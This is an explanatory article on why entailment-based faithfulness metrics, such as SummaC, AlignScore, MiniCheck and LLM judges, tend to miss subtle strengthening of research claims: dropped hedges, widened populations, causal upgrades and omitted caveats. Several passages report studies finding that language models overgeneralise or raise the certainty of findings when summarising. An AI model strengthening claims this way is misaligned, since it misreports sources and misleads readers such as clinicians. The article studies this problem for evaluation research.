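# Why entailment-based faithfulness checks miss subtle claim strengthening

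## What is claim strengthening, and what do faithfulness metrics check?

Claim strengthening is any change of wording that makes a restated claim go further than the claim in its source. It turns up wherever people or language models summarise, paraphrase or report on research. Take a sentence of the kind that closes many medical abstracts:

> In adults over 65, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls.

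Here are three altered versions, each stronger than the original in its own way:

- Dropped hedge: "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug is associated with fewer falls."
- Widened population: "In adults, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls."
- Causal upgrade: "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug reduces falls."

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits a claim's commitment, meaning how firmly the writer asserts it. The hedge here is "may", and removing it raises the commitment. The widened version keeps "may" but broadens the scope, which is the set of people, cases and conditions the claim covers. A finding about the over-65s now covers 30-year-olds. The causal upgrade turns a claim that two things go together into a claim that one causes the other. People who take a drug every day may be healthier or better looked after than people who don't, in which case the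 association would hold even if the drug did nothing.

The causal version also loses the "may", because a plain causal claim can't include one. "May reduce falls" is a conditional causal claim that sits between the two versions, and going from it to "reduces falls" also counts as a causal upgrade. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, graded health news on a similar scale, with "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" two levels below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". In real summaries the changes often occur together, as in "The drug prevents falls", which contains all three.

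### Faithful, true and calibrated

A text is faithful when its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. A true statement can therefore be unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* with machine-written summaries of BBC news articles. One summary correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, but the year appeared nowhere in the article. They called such additions factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them when they improved the summary, but reported that researchers had reached no consensus on whether such additions are acceptable.

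In *TRUE*, a survey and comparison of faithfulness metrics, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) took the stricter view that a statement should be judged only against the information in the source. They reasoned that anyone can check the source, while judgments about what is true of the world depend on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs.

In the BBC summaries, the distinction between unfaithful and false claims made little practical difference, because over 90% of the material that models brought in from outside the article was wrong. Strengthened claims, however, can easily be true. Suppose a large randomised trial later establishes that the drug prevents falls in people over 65. "Reduces falls" is then a true statement about the drug, but it is still an unfaithful report of the earlier study, which found a possible association. A reviewer who relies on that report will count one too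 many studies that demonstrate an effect. Only checking the sentence against its source will reveal the problem, because the sentence is true.

Calibration is a third property, which compares stated confidence with how often one turns out to be right over many predictions. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Faithfulness instead compares the confidence of a restatement with that of its source. A language model whose training data included the later trial might have strong evidence for writing "reduces falls", but it would still be misreporting the study it was given. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat expressed certainty as separate from both factual truth and calibration.

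### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

One family of faithfulness metrics relies on natural language inference (NLI), as do parts of the others. An NLI model takes a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis to judge against it. It then assigns the pair one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Given the premise "The trial enrolled 400 women in Leeds", the hypothesis "The trial enrolled women" is labeled entailment, and "The trial enrolled only men" is labeled contradiction. "The trial enrolled women with diabetes" is neutral because the premise gives no information about the women's health.

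NLI models learn these labels from examples that people wrote. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 such pairs. They showed each crowdworker a premise and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The workers could draw on the premise and their knowledge of the world, so entailment in this corpus is looser than logical proof and closer to what a sensible reader would take to be true.

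Four more people labelled each pair in the test portion, and the majority label was used. Individual labels matched it about 89% of the time, though all five people agreed on only 58% of pairs. One pair resembles a claim whose population has been widened. The premise describes children who tend gardens and have gained a new appreciation of the land, and the hypothesis is that all of the children love working in their gardens. All four of the additional labellers chose neutral.

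To test faithfulness with NLI, a metric treats the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. The score is the probability of entailment, so neutral and contradictory hypotheses should both score low.

### The three families of metric

**Entailment metrics** take in the source and the generated text and apply an NLI model to them. Source documents run much longer than the sentence pairs on which NLI models train, and Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed this mismatch for the poor results of earlier attempts. Their remedy was to cut both texts into sentences and score every pairing. In the simpler of their two versions, each summary sentence keeps its best score against any source sentence, and the summary's score is the average of those best scores:

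$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,P(\text{entailment}\mid d_i, s_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is a sentence of the source document and $s_j$ is one of the $m$ sentences of the summary. Newer entailment models can take the whole source as input at once. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a model from the MiniCheck family to label each summary sentence as supported or unsupported by the full document, and the score is the share of sentences labeled supported. A four-sentence summary with one sentence labeled unsupported scores 0.75. People still build such models partly because they cost less to use. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a small MiniCheck model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark for roughly 1/400 of the price.

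**Question-answering metrics** use one model to select short spans of the generated text and write a question that each span answers. Another model answers the questions from the source alone, or returns "no answer". The metric compares the two answers to each question, by counting shared words or running an NLI model on them, and combines the results into a score. In one example from *TRUE*, a news report gives the activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 92, but the summary gives it as 87. A question about her age would therefore produce different answers and lower the score. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, describe the usual score as the proportion of questions, from 0 to 1, on which the answers agree.

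**LLM judges** are large language models that receive the source, the generated text and an instruction to assess one against the other. They need no separate matching step because the model makes the comparison itself, and the form of the score depends on the prompt. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) give the model two worked examples and ask for a score from 5 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for the factual accuracy of language models, uses a stricter yes-or-no judgement. A response passes only if the supplied material supports every claim that needs support. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge the responses, and the benchmark averages their two pass rates. Malin and colleagues found that LLM judges commonly agree with human ratings better than other metrics do.

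### Why a few words matter

The widened version of the example differs from its source by two words out of fifteen, but that difference determines whether a doctor with a 45-year-old patient has any evidence to go on. Belem and colleagues describe a similar case in which a paraphrase dropped a hedge. A radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase stated it as the cause, which could lead a clinician to treat the disease too early.

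The best evidence of an effect on readers comes from Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*. They showed 900 people, nearly all of them patients or caregivers, a news story about a drug treatment, either as published or rewritten without spin. Spin meant misrepresentation that made a treatment look more effective or safer than the results showed, including causal claims from non-randomised studies and the extension of animal results to humans. Readers then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. For laboratory and animal studies, the average was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without; for late-stage randomised trials, it was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. These differences are large, but the rewriting removed every kind of spin at once and added explicit cautions, so the trials do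 not isolate the effect of omitting a single "may".

Careful wording may also protect readers less than scientists hope. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y tend to conclude that X causes Y. Changing "is associated with" to "causes" may therefore state a conclusion that a lay reader would have drawn anyway. The change does more harm to a reader who knows the convention, because it removes the word "associated", which signals that the study could not establish a cause.

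Once such a signal is lost, no later reader can restore it from the summary alone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented news article through chains of 100 model calls, each of which relayed the important parts to the next. The name of the city survived in every chain, but hedged wording had a half-life of one step. A final instruction to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing. Across their studies, people rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals. These results come from one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and in a separate test the chains made hedged texts more assertive but toned down very assertive ones.

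But strengthening is common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that three widely used models overgeneralised in 26–73% of summaries. Belem and colleagues found that the level of certainty changed in up to 75% of rewrites, and that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that the most capable models of late 2026 still overstate what related papers establish, yet recognise most of these overstatements when asked to check the papers separately.

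A faithfulness metric should guard against claim strengthening. It can catch an invented age or name, but subtler errors are harder to detect. Honovich and colleagues examined 180 cases that at least one of their three best metrics got wrong, and found that 21 were subtle inconsistencies. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that any automatic evaluator's verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning at issue (invariance) and change when even a small edit alters that meaning (sensitivity). A metric can satisfy invariance by never changing its verdict, and a wrong age is an easy test of sensitivity. A metric that passes that test may still miss a strengthened claim.

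## Would a perfect test of entailment catch a strengthened claim?

A perfect test of entailment would catch most strengthened claims. In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the text is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Whether this relation holds between two sentences doesn't depend on a model's output. An NLI model only estimates it, so the model's mistakes are not evidence against the relation itself. A perfect test here means one that always judges the relation correctly.

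A perfect entailment test would reject "the drug reduces falls" if the source said only that the drug may reduce falls. A faithfulness metric takes the source as its premise and the stronger sentence as its hypothesis, and "may reduce" does not entail "reduces", because the drug could turn out to do nothing. The entailment holds only in the other direction. When a metric accepts such a sentence, most likely either the model misjudged the pair or the metric gave it the wrong pair to judge. There are also some kinds of strengthening that even a perfect entailment test can't detect.

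### Hedges on a scale

Hedges can be ranked by strength. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) uses a scale from the linguist Laurence Horn that runs *certain, likely, possible*. Each word entails the ones after it and none before it. If it is certain that the drug reduces falls, it is likely, and if it is likely, it is possible. A second scale, *impossible, unlikely, uncertain*, does the same for negative claims. A summary that turns "unlikely to damage the liver" into "does not damage the liver" therefore also strengthens the claim, even though it sounds reassuring.

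In the falls example, "may be associated with fewer falls" says only that the association is *possible*. Without "may", the sentence asserts the association outright, which is a stronger claim than saying it is *likely*. The source doesn't entail the stronger claim, so the test rejects it.

Strict entailment ignores what a sentence suggests beyond its literal meaning, and the ordering of hedges depends on ignoring it. A writer who chooses "may" usually suggests that she doesn't know, so a reader could object that "reduces" can't entail "may reduce". Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the textbook example: "Some students managed to pass the exam" strongly suggests that some failed, but would still be true if everyone had passed. Language models don't reliably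 follow the ordering of hedges. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), most of the 29 models tested leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" regardless of the inference.

### When a wider term can replace a narrower one

"Adults" is a wider term than "adults over 65" because it covers all the same people and others besides. Whether the wider term can replace the narrower one without risking a falsehood depends on the words around it, and the rule that governs this is called monotonicity. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, list the pattern for each common quantifier. Applied to the population in a medical claim, it looks like this:

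| Original sentence | Widen to "adults" | Narrow to "adults over 80" |
|---|---|---|
| Some adults over 65 had fewer falls. | Valid | Invalid |
| All adults over 65 had fewer falls. | Invalid | Valid |
| No adults over 65 had a stroke. | Invalid | Valid |
| The trial did not enrol any adults over 65. | Invalid | Valid |
| Most adults over 65 had fewer falls. | Invalid | Invalid |

Widening the group from over-65s to adults is valid under "some", because the people who make the first sentence true are also adults and so make the second true. It isn't valid under "all", because the 30-year-olds might be different. "No" and negation behave like "all" here, which matters for safety claims, because an absence of strokes among the over-65s doesn't show that younger adults had none. Under "most", neither widening nor narrowing the group is valid.

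The direction can also differ between parts of one sentence. "All the patients had a hip fracture" entails "All the patients had a fracture", so deleting "hip" is harmless. Deleting it from "No patients had a hip fracture" strengthens the claim, since a patient may have broken a wrist. A metric that had learned to treat "hip fracture" and "fracture" as nearly equivalent would wrongly accept the second deletion along with the first.

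MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, built a program around such rules. Natural logic works on the words of ordinary sentences without translating them into logical symbols. Their program turns the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time, works out how each edit changes the meaning, adjusts for the surrounding words and combines the results. By default it treats a deletion as safe, since a red car is a car. MacCartney and Manning noted that most entailment systems of the time relied on the same idea, penalising content added to the hypothesis but not content deleted from the premise. Two of the three changes in the falls example are deletions, of "may" and "over 65".

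Some deletions need special treatment. MacCartney and Manning gave "alleged" as an example, because an alleged spy may not be a spy. Hedges such as "possible" behave the same way. But their program treated auxiliary verbs as adding no meaning, so "is sleeping" and "sleeps" counted as equivalent. If applied to "may", which is also an auxiliary verb, this shortcut would make "may reduce" equivalent to "reduces", even though the underlying logic distinguishes them.

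The widened version of the falls example, "In adults, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls", has no quantifier. If "in adults" means "in all adults", the source doesn't entail the sentence, so the test rejects it. More often, an association is an average over a group, and averages behave like "most". A drug can be associated with fewer falls among the over-65s but not among adults as a whole, or the other way round, so the test rejects the sentence on this reading too. It would accept the sentence only if "in adults" meant "in some adults".

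### From association to cause

A perfect test also rejects the upgrade from association to causation, since the association could hold even if the drug did nothing. Strictly, causation doesn't entail association either. Suppose doctors prescribe the drug mainly to frail patients. Its users might then fall as often as everyone else even though the drug prevents some of their falls, so the causal claim would be true without any association. In practice, a cause usually brings an association with it. Conditional causal claims are simpler, because "reduces falls" does entail "may reduce falls", and the upgrade from "may reduce" to "reduces" only removes a hedge.

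### Testing in both directions

A perfect entailment test would reject a strengthened claim but would not identify it as strengthened. MacCartney and Manning distinguish seven relations between two expressions and show how the usual three labels group them. The neutral label covers both pairs where the hypothesis entails the premise and unrelated pairs, so "The drug reduces falls" gets the same label as a sentence about the weather. The entailment label likewise covers both exact paraphrases and weakened claims.

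Running the test a second time with the texts swapped separates these cases. Suppose the source sentence is "The drug is likely to prevent falls":

| Restatement | Source entails restatement? | Restatement entails source? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug probably prevents falls. | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| The drug may prevent falls. | Yes | No | Weakened |
| The drug prevents falls. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
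| The drug may prevent falls and fractures. | No | No | Incomparable |

The last restatement expresses less commitment than the source but adds an outcome. Neither entails the other, so the two-way test can't identify the restatement as strengthened. It falls in the same row as contradictions and irrelevant remarks.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) deals with the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into formal notation, which is a cleaner case for testing entailment in both directions. A checker that tests only whether the translation implies the original will pass a translation that is too strong, because it implies the original and more. A checker that tests only whether the original implies the translation will miss translations that are too weak. Faithfulness metrics use this second test, from the source to the restatement, so on logic alone they should miss weakening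 and catch strengthening.

Swapping whole documents doesn't work, however, because a source contains far more than its summary, so even an excellent summary won't entail it. *Focus On Facts* (2026) illustrates the problem with a similarity model rather than an entailment test. The model had learned from its training examples that equivalent texts share all their facts. Human experts rated a summary of a football story about Chelsea and Yoshinori Muto 5 out of 5 for consistency, but the model gave it 0.45, only because it left out details.

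The second test therefore needs claims that have already been matched. *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering* (Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021) had such pairs. It tested machine-written answers in one direction against the passages that supplied the information, and in both directions against a reference answer to the same question. About 97% of answers passed the one-way test, and 46–48% passed the two-way test. The gap shows how much stricter the two-way test is, but it doesn't measure strengthening, since an answer could also fail by leaving something out.

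Ordinary summaries don't come with reference answers, so a program has to find the source claim that each summary claim restates. A wrong match can hide a strengthened claim. If a paper's introduction mentions that an older drug "reduces falls", and the program matches the summary's "reduces falls" to that sentence, the summary may look like a perfect paraphrase.

### Caveats left out

Suppose an abstract contains these two sentences:

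> Patients who took the drug had fewer falls in the first six months. By the end of the year, the difference had disappeared.

A summary that repeats the first sentence and leaves out the second is fully entailed, but a reader will conclude that the drug works better than the study found. A perfect test applied to each sentence of the summary will never detect this strengthening by omission, because the source entails every sentence.

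Under strict logic, further premises never cancel an entailment, so giving the test the whole source makes no difference. But readers do change their inferences as they read on. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues take an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, where "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really". Someone may infer from the first sentence alone that the tree was happy, but not from both together. Similarly, a scientific paper may report a result in one paragraph and explain in the next that it vanishes after a correction. A metric that keeps the best score against any single source sentence, like the one Laban and colleagues built, can match the summary to the result and ignore the correction.

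Summaries have to leave things out, so a check shouldn't penalise every omission, and entailment doesn't determine which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, separates coverage from salience. Coverage is whether the summary contains a piece of information, and an entailment test run from summary to source could approximate it. Salience is the probability that a clinician would have included the information, which depends on what clinicians need to know. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a narrower question in a checklist for judging summaries of conversations, which is whether an omission makes a statement in the summary misleading, as when the summary reports an outcome but not its later reversal. That question is closer to claim strengthening, because the importance of a caveat depends on the claim it limits.

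It isn't settled whether a misleading omission counts as an error. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists the removal of crucial context, along with sentence fragments and questions, among the things that make a summary hard to judge.

The most direct measurements of how automatic checks handle omissions concern LLM judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes based on recorded consultations, made a flawed copy of each, and checked how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, judges scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered and 0.50–0.63 when it was something missing. Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because there is no text to point at. An entailment test has the same problem, since it has to start from a sentence that is there.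 Fox and colleagues did better by listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. This is in effect the second direction of the two-way test, with the matching done first. Even so, their more sensitive method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The missing items were clinical facts, not caveats on research findings, so the evidence for strengthened claims is indirect.

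### Generics and attribution

Monotonicity rules depend on a quantifier, and much scientific writing leaves it out. "Older adults benefit from the drug" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. The missing quantifier can't be "all", because "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. It can't be "most", because "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only females do. "Some" is too weak, because some birds are pets but nobody would conclude that birds are pets. Widening "Older adults benefit" to "Adults benefit" is valid under "some" and invalid under "all" or "most", so there is no agreed answer for even a perfect test to return. Experiments are needed to find out how people read such sentences.

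A change of tense can also turn a result into a generic. "The drug reduced falls" reports what happened in one trial, while "The drug reduces falls" describes what the drug does in general. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) created an early and influential entailment dataset, mostly from news, and told their annotators to ignore tense because the two texts might date from different times. That rule is sensible for news, but in a research summary, a change of tense may be the only sign that a general claim began as a single result.

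Attribution causes a different problem, because "The study suggests that the drug reduces falls" doesn't entail "The drug reduces falls". A study can suggest something false. Whether the inference holds depends on the verb. MacCartney and Manning note that "he admitted that he knew" implies that he knew, while "he wanted to fly" leaves open whether he flew. "Suggests" is like "wanted" in this respect. A strict test will therefore reject every summary that drops "the study suggests that", even when readers know they are reading about a study.

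*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tries to address this by instructing a language model. Under its rule, "John highlights that transparent communication is a critical part of Project Alpha" doesn't entail that transparent communication is a critical part of the project. As an exception, a restatement may drop phrases such as "According to" followed by a citation. This makes sense when the phrase only identifies the source, but "suggests" also hedges the claim. A metric that extended the exception to "suggests" would miss dropped hedges, but without that extension it would flag many harmless summaries.

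### How far a claim has moved

Extending a finding from people over 65 to people over 60 is a small step compared with extending it to everyone. The original finding strictly entails neither broader claim, so a yes-or-no entailment test gives both the same result.

The probability that an NLI model attaches to its answer measures its confidence in that answer, not how far a claim overstates its source. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the premise that a person flips a coin and the hypothesis that it comes up heads. A model should be certain that the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis has an even chance of being true. A tiny overstatement can therefore get as low an entailment score as a gross one.

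Zhang and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale: very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible and impossible. The scale records more detail, but it grades how likely the hypothesis is given the premise. A finding that exercise improved sleep in a group of nurses makes it quite likely that exercise improves sleep in people generally. That restatement would get a high grade even though it covers far more people than the study did.

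### The "most likely" definition

The discussion so far has assumed strict entailment, but the people who built entailment datasets mostly worked with a looser relation. According to Dagan and colleagues, a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used this wording. An earlier definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) required only that people could infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T, though its guidelines already instructed annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not completely certain.

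Applied to hedges, the definition can be restated as a threshold:

$$T \text{ entails } H \quad\text{if}\quad P(H \mid T) \geq \theta, \qquad \theta < 1$$

Here $P(H \mid T)$ is how probable H seems to a typical reader of T, and $\theta$ is the threshold at which that reader counts H as "most likely" true. Suppose the source says "The drug is likely to prevent falls" and the restatement says "The drug prevents falls". A reader who trusts the source will think the restatement is likely to be true. If "likely" is enough to reach the threshold, the looser definition counts the restatement as entailed and fails to separate the top two steps of the hedge scale. A strengthened "may" should be easier to catch, since a bare possibility doesn't make a claim most likely true.

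In practice the annotators went further than that. In one example that Dagan and colleagues chose to illustrate their dataset, the text dates the first settlements on the site of Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The hypothesis leaves out "perhaps", and the correct answer is "True". In another, the government *claims* that two out of three Americans are fat, the hypothesis states it as a fact, and the answer is again "True". Dagan and colleagues acknowledged that neither inference was certain. They did reject a hypothesis that widened the scope of a claim, since "Time Warner is the world's largest media and Internet company" doesn't entail that it is the world's largest company. Three examples can't establish how the whole dataset treats such changes, but they show that a dropped hedge could count as a correct inference under the official definition.

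There is a good case for the looser standard. One of the dataset's texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he might have been wounded that May and died the following year, but a search engine that withheld the answer for that reason would not be much use. Dagan and colleagues wanted a relation that matched the inferences people expect from such tools. Strict methods also did badly on real text. MacCartney and Manning report that one system based on formal logic could find a proof for fewer than 4% of the dataset's test problems, although half of the problems were true entailments.

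These arguments concern finding information, where missing a good answer is a serious error and a slight overstatement does little harm. When checking a summary, missing a slight overstatement is the more serious error, because that is what the checker is meant to find.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to defining entailment by what typical readers infer, which they call "entailment by democracy". They argue that this describes how people infer but provides no standard for deciding whether an inference is correct, and that a model can score well by copying common mistakes. For example, Gershman and Ullman found that readers of "is associated with" tend to conclude "causes", so a definition based on typical readers may count the causal claim as entailed.

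Korman and colleagues object instead to the word "likely". John enters a raffle with a million tickets. He almost certainly lost, but "John entered the raffle" doesn't entail "John lost the raffle". They would require that a typical reader be justified in inferring H itself, not merely that H is probably true. This handles hedges, because "likely to prevent falls" justifies inferring "probably prevents falls" but not "prevents falls".

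It handles scope less well. Korman and colleagues allow for background knowledge and accept that entailment may differ between groups of readers. A pharmacologist who knows that the drug works the same way at every age might justifiably extend the result to younger adults, and for her the widened claim would be entailed. A faithfulness metric would still have to reject it, because the support comes from her training and not the source.

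The looser relation also can't be relied on over a series of steps. Strict entailment is transitive, meaning that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Korman and colleagues show that textual entailment isn't, using a long proof in which each line follows easily from the one before but no ordinary reader could infer the theorem from the axioms. The population in a claim can widen in the same way. Many readers would accept that a result for people over 65 most likely holds for people over 64, and that a result for people over 64 most likely holds for people over 63. Enough such steps would extend the finding to teenagers, even though each restatement would pass a check against the one before it.

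The dataset also contained few of the borderline cases that might have exposed these problems. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to avoid examples where the inference was probable but not clearly very probable. They then discarded the 20% of pairs on which two annotators disagreed and another 13% that seemed controversial. This made the labels cleaner but removed the kind of pair on which careful readers differ, and they often differ on whether a mildly strengthened claim is entailed.

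## Do metrics built on entailment models catch it in practice?

Entailment-based metrics probably don't catch subtle strengthening reliably, although there seems to be no direct test. Such a test would score minimal pairs, which are two restatements that differ only in one hedge, population or causal verb, and check whether the stronger one scores lower. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they tested LLM judges rather than entailment metrics. The case against entailment metrics is therefore indirect, and rests on how they compute a score, tests of the NLI models inside them, and experiments with other kinds of error.

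### How four metrics compute a score

SummaC (2021), the entailment metric in *TRUE* (2022), AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) cover the main designs. Their original benchmark results are outdated, but people still use the designs. In late 2025, *PrefixNLI* scored summaries with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, then the state of the art for the task.

The simpler version of SummaC gives each summary sentence its highest entailment score against any single source sentence, then averages these scores across the summary. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a summary's three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The summary scores 0.67 even though nothing in the source supports the third sentence. To decide which scores counted as faithful, they set a threshold for each dataset using examples that people had labelled.

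A trained version, SummaC-Conv, uses a summary sentence's scores against all the source sentences, not just the best score. It sorts the scores into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the bin counts into one number. It then averages these numbers across the summary as before.

For the metric in *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult NLI pairs. The score is the model's probability of entailment, computed without splitting any text.

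AlignScore falls between these two designs. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how the metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generated text into sentences. A model scores each sentence against each chunk, and the metric averages the best score for each sentence. The model was trained on seven tasks, including NLI, paraphrase detection and rating how similar two texts are. A hedged sentence and its unhedged copy are very similar, so training on paraphrase and similarity may make the model less sensitive to the difference.

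MiniCheck scores each sentence between 0 and 1 against a whole document and counts it as supported if the score exceeds 0.5. If there are several documents, support from one is enough. The share of supported sentences can then serve as the summary's score.

Splitting the source into single sentences creates a particular problem for populations. Abstracts often name the participants in one sentence and give the result in another:

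> The trial enrolled 400 adults over 65. Daily use of the drug was associated with fewer falls.

Suppose one source sentence says the participants were adults over 65, and the next says daily use of the drug was associated with fewer falls. The summary "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug was associated with fewer falls" is faithful, but SummaC compares it with each source sentence separately, and neither supports all of it. A summary that leaves out the population matches the second sentence exactly, so it can get a better score. Laban and colleagues recognised that an NLI model may fail to confirm a sentence that combines two source sentences if it sees only one at a time. The other three metrics take in more text at once, so they should avoid this problem in a short abstract.

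### One strengthened sentence in five

Suppose two summaries of the same paper have five sentences each. Summary A stays close to the source's wording but turns "may be associated with fewer falls" into "reduces falls". Summary B strengthens nothing but words everything more freely. The scores in this table are invented, and they assume that the NLI model recognises the strengthened sentence:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
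|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 3 (falls) | **0.10** | 0.78 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sentence 5 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The average puts A slightly ahead of B, and both would pass a threshold of 0.5. Taking the fraction of supported sentences, as people do with MiniCheck, gives A 0.80 and B 1.00, which ranks them correctly. The minimum separates them most clearly, and Honovich and colleagues suggested it as a possible remedy for metrics that average. But one harmless paraphrase with a low score would make a faithful summary fail.

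Changing how the scores combine helps only if the NLI model gives the strengthened sentence a low score. If the model gave that sentence 0.90, A would have an average of 0.96 and a minimum of 0.90, and every method would pass it. This happens with subtle errors. In one case from *TRUE*, the source said that "philately" is the English version of a French word, and the generated text called it a French word. All three of the best metrics got this wrong, including the one that doesn't average.

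### Why an NLI model might accept a strengthened claim

A model that has rarely seen "may reduce" paired with "reduces" in training is unlikely to learn to treat them differently. There seems to be no published count of hedged or causal pairs in these metrics' training data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The training examples in *MiniCheck* (2024) teach the model to notice missing evidence. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact of a claim needed two sentences to support it. It then wrote new versions with one of the two sentences missing, so that the document no longer supported the claim. A strengthened claim is a different kind of error, because the evidence is present but weaker than the claim.

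A second set of examples began with real documents. GPT-4 summarised a short chunk of each in one sentence, and the researchers assumed that this sentence was faithful, so the training data would have labelled any overstatement as supported. The assumption is doubtful for scientific text, given how often Peters and Chin-Yee found models overgeneralising, though errors are probably rarer in one-sentence summaries of short chunks. These two sets supplied 14,000 of the 35,000 training examples. The rest came from Adversarial NLI, which may well include some hedged claims.

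Almost all the words in the strengthened versions of the falls sentence also appear in the source. The source contains all 13 words of the widened version, 13 of the 14 in the version without "may", and 10 of the 11 in the causal version. A model that treats shared words as evidence of entailment would accept all three.

NLI models do take shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small classifier on SNLI, a dataset built around image captions. The classifier was 89.4% accurate with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 61.6% accurate with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A shortcut that ignores the premise can't detect strengthening, because "The drug reduces falls" doesn't show whether the source included "may". This result shows that a model can score well above chance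 without comparing the texts, but not that it relies on word overlap in particular.

Length can mislead NLI models too. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translated legal rules into formal logic and back into English, then used an NLI model to compare each rebuilt rule with the original. The model applied the label "strengthened" mainly to rules whose formal versions were equivalent. The paper attributes this to the rebuilt text being wordier, which the model treated as a sign of a stricter rule. Dropping a hedge or a population qualifier strengthens a claim but shortens the sentence, so a model that treats longer text as stricter would tend to rate the strengthened claim as weaker.

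Logicians call a context upward monotone if a term in it can be replaced with a broader one without making a true sentence false, as with "some", and downward monotone if the term can only be replaced with a narrower one, as with "no". Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, built a test set called MED to see whether NLI models handle both correctly. The best models of the time scored under 55% and did especially badly in downward contexts.

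According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), models trained on the usual datasets tend to treat every context as upward monotone, so in downward contexts they consistently predict the opposite of the right label. Such a model would accept the step from "No adults over 65 had a stroke" to "No adults had a stroke". It would probably also accept a widened population in a claim about averages, where neither widening nor narrowing the population is valid.

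Better training can fix some of this. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested whether models could learn that "dance" entails "move" but "not move" entails "not dance", and every model learned to solve the task. But the task covers only negation. When Yanaka and colleagues added monotonicity examples to the training data, the results suggested that the models still had trouble generalising across upward and downward contexts.

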